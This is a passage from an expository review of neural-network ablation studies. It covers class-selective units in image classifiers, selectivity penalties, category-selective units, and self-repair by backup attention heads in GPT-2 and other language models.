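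$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.1} \approx 4.5 \text{ images} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Accuracy on a typical class would change by only a couple of points. But the largest of 365 independent normal values is on average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the worst-hit class would seem to lose about 6.6 points. A researcher who reported only this class would wrongly conclude that the unit was specialised.

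Chance on this scale does not account for the results of Zhou and colleagues. Under these assumptions, only about one unit in a thousand would lower some class's accuracy by more than 10 points when removed, but more than half of the units in conv5 did. Chance alone would push the typical unit past 10 points only if removing it changed the result for nearly a quarter of all images, which is hard to believe of one unit among 256. Losses of 23 or 50 points are far larger than this model would produce. On ImageNet, however, Zhou and colleagues had 1,000 classes with 50 test images each. If removing a unit again changed 5% of results in each direction, the largest loss from chance would be about 14 points, so a 10-point loss there would mean very little.

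The classes that improve also help test whether the changes are due to chance. If chance alone explained them, the largest gain should be about as big as the largest loss. Zhou and colleagues found that a few classes improved after each removal, but only slightly, and these classes had no apparent connection with what the unit responded to. The worst-hit classes closely matched the images that activated the unit most strongly. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls hurt the classes "waterfall", "fountain" and "hot spring".

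Some gains are systematic rather than chance, because classes compete for each image. If a unit supplies evidence for one class, removing it can lead the network to classify correctly some images that it used to assign to that class by mistake. Meyes and colleagues saw accuracy on the digit 5 rise by 5.7 points after a removal that lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that ablating 26 neurons shared by "classical" and "jazz" in an audio classifier improved accuracy on "country" and "pop". An ablation therefore measures a unit's effect on the competition between classes, which can differ from how much the unit helps any one class.

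Zhou and colleagues ran a control for both chance and the rotation problem. They rotated the layer's activation space at random, set one of the new axes to zero, and rotated back. In both AlexNet and a more modern network, ResNet18, the largest loss in any class was smaller when they removed random directions than when they removed units. Picking the worst of many classes inflates both sets of results, so it cannot explain the difference. These units are therefore not arbitrary axes, unlike the neurons in the hand-worked triangle. But a random direction overlaps only a little with any unit, so it is a weak comparison. The control does not rule out that some well-chosen combination of units carries information about beds better than any single unit does.

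Zhou and colleagues also removed several units in turn, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by over 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. They appear to have chosen the units and measured the damage on the same images, so selection bias would exaggerate these losses somewhat too.

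Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in their later study of scene classes by ranking units on training images and measuring the damage on held-out ones, and they still found the effect. Removing only the four most important units for "ski resort" reduced accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 64.0%. When they removed the top 20 units for each of the 365 classes in turn, accuracy on that class fell to 53.0% on average, so the near-total loss for ski resorts was typical.

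These percentages understate the damage because they average the network's accuracy at recognising the class with its accuracy at rejecting other scenes. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it recognised about 63% of ski resorts with all units intact (the 81.4% result) and about 28% without the four units.

A unit's preferred class is a much weaker guide to which class its removal damages most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the most damaged class from a unit's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of units from networks not used in training, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing, so selectivity is informative. Some of the errors may come from noise in the target, since chance can decide which of several damaged classes suffers most.

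Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom were on the original team, responded in a review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They accept that some highly selective units are critical for individual classes. But they report a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude between selectivity and the largest class loss, and stress that many selective units were unimportant even by this measure. Zhou and colleagues had called the same relationship particularly strong. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, so on this figure "weak" is the better description.

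### What makes a bed unit

One reason for the weak correlation is that the class selectivity index rewards a preference for a single class, but a useful unit may detect a concept that several classes share. Bau and colleagues labelled units by comparing where in an image they were active with where a separate vision model found objects, materials and colours. They found that the units that best matched one of these concepts were important to many classes, while units important to one class or none were harder to interpret. For example, a bed is evidence for a bedroom, a youth hostel and a hotel room, so a good bed detector should respond to all three.

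The name "bed unit" is justified in that beds appear in the images that activate the unit most strongly, and removing it mainly impairs classification of the kinds of scene in which beds matter. The ablation shows that the unit has a selective effect on performance.

The unit may also respond to things other than beds, and it may not respond to every bed. The matching method counts a unit as a detector if the region where it is active and the region the object occupies overlap by more than 4% of their combined area. This is a lenient standard, but a unit that exceeds it only modestly can still be informative. Bau and colleagues' airplane unit had an overlap of 9%, and a simple threshold on its activation separated airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy on a different dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

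Gale and colleagues found that the units that best matched "bus" in three networks were activated just as strongly by many other images. They accept that ablating selective units tends to hurt classification of the corresponding category more than others, but they think the units respond to unknown features that are only weakly correlated with the category. They consider "object detector" too strong a term. Whether the term fits is partly a matter of definition, but their measurements rule out the stronger reading, that one can tell from the unit's activity alone whether the object is present.

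The network can still recognise bedrooms without this unit, though it recognises 30 fewer of the 200 bedroom images. Bau and colleagues found that several units often match the same concept, and Zhou and colleagues found that the damage grew as they removed five and then ten units. Both findings suggest that the information is spread over a group of units.

The unit's role is less certain than its name suggests. If later layers use it as evidence of a bed, removing it should hurt recognition of bedrooms when the bed is in view but make little difference when the photograph shows only the wardrobe. Accuracy on the whole class averages over both kinds of photograph.

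Bau and colleagues provide some evidence of this more specific kind. They imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The alteration made the four units most important for ski resorts less active, and made units for beds, heads and sofas more active in places where the image had no such objects. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those whose removal mattered most for the two classes involved. This fits the idea that the network classifies scenes by weighing the objects in them, but an alteration that changes many units at once cannot show what each one contributes.

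Concluding that the network has a separable function for recognizing bedrooms takes a further inference. The evidence is against locating such a function in this unit, because removing the unit harmed the classification of youth hostels more than that of bedrooms.

### Selectivity and importance in 2026

AlexNet and the other networks in these experiments are now historical, but the distinction they led to, between a unit's contribution to overall performance and its contribution to particular classes, has held up. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) cites both 2018 results, one for each kind of contribution, and does not treat them as contradictory.

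The contrast between units may be sharper in larger vision models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 5 billion parameters and looked for "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same inputs in independently trained models. The number of these neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share would fall by 60%. As models grew, the proportion of neurons that responded to a single coherent feature rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. Dravid and colleagues measured responses but did not ablate the vision neurons, so we don't know whether the most selective ones also become more important.

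A recent direct test found selectivity to be a bad guide to which neurons matter for reconstruction. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, used a model that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images, which contain a grainy noise called speckle. They gave selected neurons in a noisy run the activations those neurons had on the clean image, rather than removing them. Restoring the 36 neurons most selective for speckle made the reconstruction slightly worse (−2.5% recovery), while restoring 64 other neurons recovered 44.1% of the accuracy lost to noise. On clean images, ablating those 64 also did far more damage than ablating comparable control sets.

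The comparison is not quite fair, because all 64 neurons were in the first of the layers tested, where restoration works best, and only three of the speckle-selective neurons were. But in a follow-up in deeper layers with equal numbers of neurons, the selective ones again did worse, at −3.1% compared with 18.8% for the others. Singh and Krishna had chosen the more effective neurons by estimating how much each one's activation affected the reconstruction, and confirmed the choice on new scenes. A more serious limitation is that the model needs to ignore speckle, so neurons that respond to it may be less useful than neurons that respond to beds are to a network that classifies rooms.

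Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, make a similar distinction within image classifiers. They estimate each feature map's contribution, meaning how much its activity raises or lowers the network's output, and note that a very active unit may lower the output for the class the network predicts. In a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, they removed the 2% of feature maps in a layer selected by their contributions to the class "black widow". Accuracy fell sharply on that class but was largely unaffected on others. Across ImageNet classes, they could eliminate recognition of a class by removing fewer feature maps when they selected them by contribution rather than activation. The method worked less well in a vision transformer.

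Some newer work gives weaker evidence that single components matter. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight features found by a sparse autoencoder in an aircraft classifier. Suppressing one feature at a time lowered the score for the correct aircraft by an average of 0.007 and never changed the predicted class, even though the features picked out regions of the image that mattered to the prediction. Although the sample is small, the result suggests that replacing units with better-isolated features does not by itself produce parts that matter individually.

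Selectivity can still help researchers find important units when they remove enough of them together. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10% most face-selective units in a vision model selectively impaired face recognition. It also concludes that face recognition does not depend on units elsewhere, but the experiment does not show this, because the remaining units could contribute too.

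## Removing groups of units and training without selectivity

Removing one unit at a time has two limits. It can hide what the unit contributes if other units do the same job. It also doesn't show whether the network had to learn such a unit, because the network learned its other weights with that unit present. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, raise both objections to earlier work, including the 2018 study that Morcos led.

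The objections require different experiments. Researchers can test whether a trained network uses a set of units by removing the whole set at once, which prevents some of the units from compensating for the loss of others. They can test whether every network doing the same task must have such units only by changing the training to try to produce one without them. A single network that succeeds without such units would show that they aren't necessary, but a failure might only mean that the training method was poor.

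### Removing units in order of information

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked the neurons of small fully connected classifiers, then zeroed increasing numbers of them from the top or the bottom of the ranking. They compared the damage with that from removing neurons in random order. If a ranking reflects importance, removing neurons from the top should do more damage than random removal, and removing them from the bottom should do less.

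For the rankings, they reduced each neuron's output to a variable *T* with two values, on and off, and related it to the class *Y* of the image. Two of their measures were

$$I(T;Y) = H(T) - H(T\mid Y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{y}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{T\mid Y=y}\,\|\,P_T\big)$$

The mutual information on the left is the average amount of information *T* provides about the class. KL selectivity, on the right, measures how far the neuron's behaviour on its most distinctive class departs from its usual behaviour. The two measures can rank neurons differently. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for exactly one class has a mutual information of 0.47 bits and a KL selectivity of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A neuron that is on for five of the classes scores 1 bit on both, so it is more informative but less selective than the first.

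When Amjad and colleagues ranked all the neurons of a digit classifier together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. The effect was severe in networks trained with dropout. The likely cause was that the ranking mixed layers, as with the selectivity rankings of Morcos and colleagues. First-layer neurons carry little class information individually, so they were removed first, but the second layer depends on their output.

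Within a single layer, by contrast, removing the most informative or most selective neurons usually hurt performance more than removing random ones, and removing the least informative usually hurt it less. Amjad and colleagues call this reversal an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses in the pooled data.

Morcos and colleagues had also looked at layers separately and found no relationship in the later ones. Removing neurons in groups may have revealed a relationship that redundancy masked when neurons were removed one at a time, but the networks also differed. Amjad and colleagues tested no convolutional networks, and their results were less clear with batch normalization, which Morcos and colleagues used.

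One network for classifying CIFAR-10 photographs had considerable redundancy in its last hidden layer of 500 neurons. The network lost its ability to classify only after about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons were removed, yet 100 of those were enough for full performance. In the layer before it, only about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Removing those 70 disabled the network, while removing all the others had a negligible effect.

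The information a neuron carries on its own can also be a poor measure of its importance. Suppose two neurons are each on half the time, and an image belongs to class A exactly when one is on and the other is off. Neither neuron alone has any mutual information with the class. But a network that uses the pair to determine the class falls from perfect accuracy to chance if either neuron is zeroed. The redundant pair in the hand-worked example is the reverse: each neuron is fully informative, but the network doesn't need both.

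### Selective units that are also active

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of units from four ImageNet classifiers. For a target class such as "bookcase", they measured each unit's average activation on that class and on other classes. A unit's selectivity was the difference between these two averages, and its magnitude was its overall level of activity. They divided each layer's units into four bands by selectivity, then each band into four by magnitude, giving 16 groups of equal size.

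After zeroing a group of units, Hayne and colleagues counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. In all four networks, zeroing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage. In AlexNet, zeroing equally selective but less active groups usually did far less damage. Averaging over all selective units would therefore mix strong effects with weak ones, which they suggest is a reason earlier work found weak correlations.

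The effect varied a lot between classes. Removing the most selective and active group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but no removal lowered "junco", a bird, by more than 60. These numbers don't measure accuracy directly. If a removal pushed the correct class from first place to second on every image, the average fall would be one place, but the network would no longer get any image right.

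Zero ablation also poses a problem here because it changes a unit's output by exactly the amount of its activation, so removing more active units disturbs later layers more, whatever those units represent. This can't fully explain the results in AlexNet and VGG16, where removing active but unselective groups did little damage. It may explain more in MobileNetV2, where removing highly active groups consistently did damage. Replacing each activation with its average would have been a useful check.

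For each group, Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the target class from the activations. Probes did well on groups that preferred the target class, but also on groups that preferred the other classes. If a unit is inactive only for bookcases, for example, its inactivity is a good sign of a bookcase. But removing units of this kind hardly affected the network's recognition of the class, so the network did not depend on this information even though a probe could easily read it.

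### A penalty on selectivity

All these experiments test whether a particular trained network uses its units. Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead. A classifier normally learns by minimising a loss that measures how little probability it gives to the correct class. They added a second term:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_c$ is the network's predicted probability for class *c*. $\mu_{SI}$ is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over all layers except the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective for the network to classify anything. When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, and when α is positive, training increases it.

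They trained 20 networks for each setting. ResNet18 learned Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, while ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 learned CIFAR-10:

| Network | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.6-fold | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18 | about 3-fold | no detectable change |
| ResNet20 | about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20 | about 20-fold | about −2 points |
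| VGG16 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG16 | 10-fold | about −1 point |

In ResNet18, the best setting was α = −1, which raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy was only about 25%. In ResNet20, increasing selectivity also left many units permanently silent. Leavitt and Morcos therefore replaced the ReLU with a variant that prevents this, but accuracy still fell sharply.

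The 20-fold reduction is the strongest evidence that class-selective units are not required. It lowered the mean index in ResNet20 from 0.22 to about 0.01. Even if all the remaining selectivity were in units with an index of 1, those units would make up only about 1% of an average layer. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the penalty also discourages detectors for features that a few classes share, because their index is high too, but it hardly affects detectors for features that most classes share.

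These results are consistent with the finding that removing a bed unit damages the recognition of bedrooms, because a normally trained network can depend on such a unit even if a network trained differently works without one. The gain in ResNet18 also doesn't show that selective units were harmful in the normally trained network. Many constraints on training improve accuracy by reducing overfitting, and this one, against selectivity, helped in only one of the three networks.

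### Whether selectivity moved to other directions

A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its activation space. Each unit would then carry a mixture of features, as in the hand-worked example, and the selectivity would remain along directions that don't align with any single unit.

To test this, Leavitt and Morcos used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two sets of activations after allowing for any invertible linear transformation between them. The distance between a layer and a rotated copy of it is therefore zero. Networks with different random starting weights never match exactly, so the baseline was the distance between networks trained with the same penalty. If the penalty only caused a rotation, penalised and unpenalised networks should be no further apart than this baseline. In ResNet18, they were further apart at every penalty strength except the weakest, and in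 ResNet20 they were further apart at every strength.

This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the representation, but the new representation could still be just as selective along other directions. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the set of perpendicular axes with the highest average selectivity, using one set of images for the search and another for the measurement. The highest selectivity they found also fell as the penalty grew. They call this value an upper bound, but their search may have missed a more selective set of axes.

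The same checks guard against a network lowering a unit's index just by adding a constant to its output. The unit in the earlier example averages 4 on one class and 1 elsewhere, which gives an index of 0.6. If its output rose by 10 on every image, the averages would be 14 and 11 and the index only 0.12, but the next layer could subtract the 10 and lose nothing. Canonical correlation analysis ignores such constant shifts, and Leavitt and Morcos removed them in the search for the best axes by setting the lowest value on each axis to zero.

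In the last two convolutional layers, however, the penalty hardly changed the highest selectivity the search could find. Individual units there became less selective, but selective directions remained. A network that classifies well must have class-selective directions just before the output layer, because that layer scores each class by a weighted sum of the activations below it. The experiment shows that these directions need not line up with units and that, in earlier layers, class selectivity can be much weaker along any axes the search could find.

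### Selectivity in the first epochs

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is odd that they learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 networks as they trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). It fell back within a few epochs in the early and middle blocks of layers but stayed high in the last block.

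They then removed units at various stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle blocks, this generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, although the trend was less clear in one of the three blocks. Removing random units from these blocks did even more damage at every stage. In the last block, removing the selective units did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

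Ranadive and colleagues also applied the selectivity penalty to all but the last block, with α = −20. Applying it from the start reduced accuracy throughout training, but the network performed almost normally if the penalty began after one epoch or later. If they removed an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 further epochs to recover. They conclude that early selectivity is critical to successful training and that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network are remnants of that early selectivity.

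The timing effect is clear, but the explanation is less certain. A penalty of −1 from the start made little difference, which agrees with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that mild penalties were harmless or helpful. Strongly rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs also did harm. Ranadive and colleagues take this to mean that the network learns roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself. But any strong additional training objective might disrupt a network whose weights are still random. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help distinguish these explanations. The failure of one training method also can't prove that every network must pass through a selective phase.

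### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

Groups of units can also be selective for categories much broader than an ImageNet class. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet only to tell ImageNet photographs apart, without labels. They then tested it with a functional localizer, a set of pictures that neuroscientists use to find category-selective areas in the brain. They found four separate sets of units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes and written words, respectively.

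To measure recognition, they trained a linear readout of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on the intact network and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five guesses. Zeroing the face units in all layers lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes with the largest drops. Zeroing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. The other sets produced similar contrasts, and across all 1,000 classes the losses from different sets were almost uncorrelated (average correlation 0.02).

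Prince and colleagues chose the ten worst-hit classes using some images and measured the loss on others, to avoid selection bias. They also zeroed random sets of units of the same size, which hurt all classes about equally. This is good evidence that the network relies on these four populations for different classes.

The result is weaker evidence that the populations are named correctly. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the classes that suffered most without the face units included several dog breeds, "seat belt" and "cradle". Photographs of seat belts and cradles often contain people, and dogs have faces too, so "face units" may be an apt name. But without the word units, the network had trouble with insects as well as with padlocks and wallets. Prince and colleagues mention that ImageNet contains little text and that thin-lined objects such as insects may share features with letters.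 Under either explanation, the units do something other than process words in this task.

As in Hayne and colleagues' experiments, activity helped predict the damage. The more strongly a class activated a set of units in the intact network, the more its accuracy fell after those units were removed, with an average correlation of −0.57. The correlation was near zero for random sets. This suggests that the size of the disturbance does not fully explain the damage, although the activity of a random set probably varies less from class to class.

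*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* tests the opposite intervention, activating units instead of removing them. Its model was also trained to place similar units close together. Driving 15% of the face-selective units towards their response to faces made the model report a face for nearly every picture, whatever it showed. Driving body, scene or object units had much weaker effects. The paper concludes that the face units are sufficient for face perception. But the rest of the model was intact and processed the forced activity, so the result shows only that later stages use this activity as evidence of a face.

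### Necessary for what

Retraining after a lesion comes closer to showing what any network needs. Miao and Dobs's network recovered without its face filters, as described earlier, and also with both its face and object filters permanently off. But Miao and Dobs did not check whether other filters had become selective for faces during retraining, so the network may still need face-selective filters of some kind. Penalizing face selectivity throughout retraining could test that.

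Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in all 35 trained networks they examined. At the same strict threshold, none of 20 untrained networks had selective units for all three categories. They report that such units are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for predicting brain activity, which is easy to misread as a claim about recognition.

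In that experiment, they removed the selective units from a layer and fitted a new linear model to predict, from the remaining units, how category-selective areas of the human brain respond to photographs. The predictions were almost as good as before, but they were much worse when the model used only the selective units. Because the linear model was refitted each time, it could use any information left in the layer. The result shows that information about brain responses is spread widely across the layer. The network's later layers can't be refitted this way after an ablation, and they may still depend on the selective units.

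Dipani and Ratan Murty found that different localizers picked out very different subsets of units in the same networks, whereas the category-selective areas of the brain were stable. Prince and colleagues got similar lesion results when they changed the statistical criterion for choosing face units, but both criteria appear to have used the same pictures. These lesion results may therefore apply only to the units those pictures selected. Repeating the ablation with a second localizer would show whether the results hold more generally.

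## Attention heads that complete names, and their backups

Miao and Dobs's face network recovered from its lesion through further training, but a language model can compensate for much of a lesion without training, in the same forward pass as the ablation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this in *Interpretability in the Wild* while studying how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, predicts the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

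The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. One way to find it is to discard the repeated name and give the other. A language model assigns every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 Small averaged 3.56 on such sentences and gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

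### The circuit

Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it steers three name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary", giving that position the most weight, and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names, the team calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

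Two negative name mover heads also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) later found in *Copy Suppression* that one of them, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), more generally lowers a word's logit when earlier layers predict that word and it already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the head makes a second "love" less likely. This behavior accounts for about 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text.

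To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average output over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. Ablating the model's three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. When they remeasured each remaining head's contribution to the output, several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. The negative heads also subtracted less from the logit difference, and head 10.7 now added to it.

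The team labelled eight of the newly important heads backup name movers, using a 2% threshold that they describe as arbitrary. In the intact model, four of the eight already behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two attend mainly to "John".

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

The name movers seem essential when judged by their direct effect on the output, and almost irrelevant when judged by their total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines both in causal terms. The total effect of ablating a component, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its normal value.

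Direct effects are easy to calculate in a transformer. Each component adds its output to the running vector, and apart from a final rescaling the logits are a linear function of that vector. A logit is therefore a sum of contributions, one per component, and a single run of the intact model gives them all. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's contribution its direct effect (DE) and define

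$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit and its ablation lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Since the logit is a sum, the 0.3 must come from changes in later components or in the final rescaling.

An invented example shows how a large direct effect can go with almost no total effect. The numbers are contributions to the logit difference:

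| Component | Intact | Head A ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Negative head | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Backup head | 0.2 | 1.4 | +1.2 |
| Everything else | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.9 | −0.1 |

Head A contributes 2.0 to the intact logit difference, two thirds of the total, but ablating it lowers the difference by only 0.1. Self-repair is therefore −0.1 − (−2.0) = 1.9, of which 0.7 comes from weaker suppression and 1.2 from stronger copying.

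Both kinds of repair occur in GPT-2 Small. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair after removal of the name movers to the two negative heads. The name movers' output makes the negative heads attend more to the name and the backup heads attend less to it. Without that output, the negative heads suppress the name less and the backup heads copy it more. Both changes favour the right answer.

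Two measures give different pictures of how much head 9.9, one of the name movers, matters. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran the model on a sentence with three unrelated names and inserted the output that head 9.9 produces on the normal sentence. This raised the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head did. When they instead inserted the head's output from the unrelated sentence into a normal run, the logit difference fell by only 0.29, which ranked the head twelfth. Neither number is the head's direct effect, since later components could respond in both experiments. But the results show that the head can supply most of the answer when nothing else does, even though replacing its output has little effect when the rest of the circuit is working.

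### Compensation without dropout

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2's backups came from dropout, which disables random parts of a network throughout training and so could lead it to learn spare ones. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers by replacing their outputs with those from other prompts.

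For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of their input. When the team ablated the attention in layer 18, for instance, the attention in layer 20 contributed more than before. Later MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons, normally lowered the logit of the model's top answer, but after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

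McGrath and colleagues also report that at layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in the downstream changes. This figure measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the loss was restored. Almost all the response at that layer came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor robustness just as dropout does. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names, which supports this idea. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text, so they may just be later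 heads with the same skill. Rushing and Nanda also mention evidence against the idea, which is that some other kinds of head do not seem to have backups. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components already oppose the ablated signal in the intact model, so ablation only releases them.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested ablation on a broader range of text than names and sports facts. They ablated individual heads in several model families on text like that used in training, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B, by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. For many heads in the later layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later parts of the model made up for some of the loss, though rarely all of it.

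The share of a head's contribution that was restored after ablation also varied by token. For the same head, it could be almost all on one token and hardly any on another, and sometimes the model did better without the head. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token did not predict the effect of ablation there at all. No fixed correction, such as dividing every ablation effect by 0.3, could therefore recover what a head contributes.

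Part of the repair involves no other component taking over. Before computing the logits, the model applies LayerNorm, which divides the running vector by a factor *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head that points the same way as the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the new factor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains gets larger. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

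Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2% rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm alone restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat the figure as rough, because ratios for single tokens can be extreme and they had to cap them between 0 and 100%. They also describe it as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a model restores 60% of a head's direct effect, and LayerNorm restores 30% of the direct effect, then LayerNorm accounts for half of the self-repair.

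LayerNorm's rescaling affects a logit difference much less than a single logit, because it enlarges the logits of wrong answers along with that of the right one. In the example above, a lead of 3 over the nearest wrong answer would grow by only 0.06.

The second mechanism Rushing and Nanda identify is a small number of neurons that normally counteract the head and stop when it is ablated. They looked at the tokens where one head in Llama-7B had its largest direct effect. On over 40% of these, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of that effect. Picking the most helpful neuron separately for each token inflates this result, much as picking the worst-hit class did for image classifiers. Which neurons help most also depends on the text. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and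 Nanda suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the final layer make small changes that largely cancel out, so the few large changes would be only part of the response.

### What a deficit measures

The same loss can come from different contributions. If ablating a head lowers a logit by 0.2, the head may have contributed 0.5, of which later components restored 0.3. It may have contributed 0.2, with no change in what later components contributed. Or it may have contributed 0.1, and removing it made later components contribute 0.1 less, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage.

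The response of the remaining heads can also exaggerate a deficit, as with the silenced finches. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 heads in the name circuit with outputs from sentences with unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. Some of the damage from ablating the circuit therefore comes from the remaining heads.

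Backup heads weaken the inference from double dissociation to specialisation. Suppose heads P and Q both contribute equally to tasks X and Y, but the network has a backup for P only on task Y and a backup for Q only on task X. Ablating P then impairs X but not Y, and ablating Q impairs Y but not X. P and Q would look specialised, although only their backups are.

An ablation can cause no deficit even when the network was using the part. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model whose output is *y* = *x* + *f*, where *x* is the part's contribution and *f* is the response of the rest of the network. With erasure, *f* is always −*x*, so *y* is 0 whether or not the part is there. With self-repair, *f* is 0 while the part works and equals the missing value when the part is ablated, so *y* stays at its normal value. Ablation leaves *y* unchanged in both cases, but in the intact network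 the part produced the whole output under self-repair and made no net difference under erasure.

The direct effect is *x* in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them by itself. Telling them apart requires checking whether later components were already cancelling the part's output before the ablation. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a perfectly repaired head with a high direct effect is irrelevant or important, and the answer depends partly on which case applies.

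They are still fairly optimistic about finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head should stand out even when the network partly compensates for its removal. The name movers are a harder case, since removing all three together lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

### Regulatory heads that nobody missed

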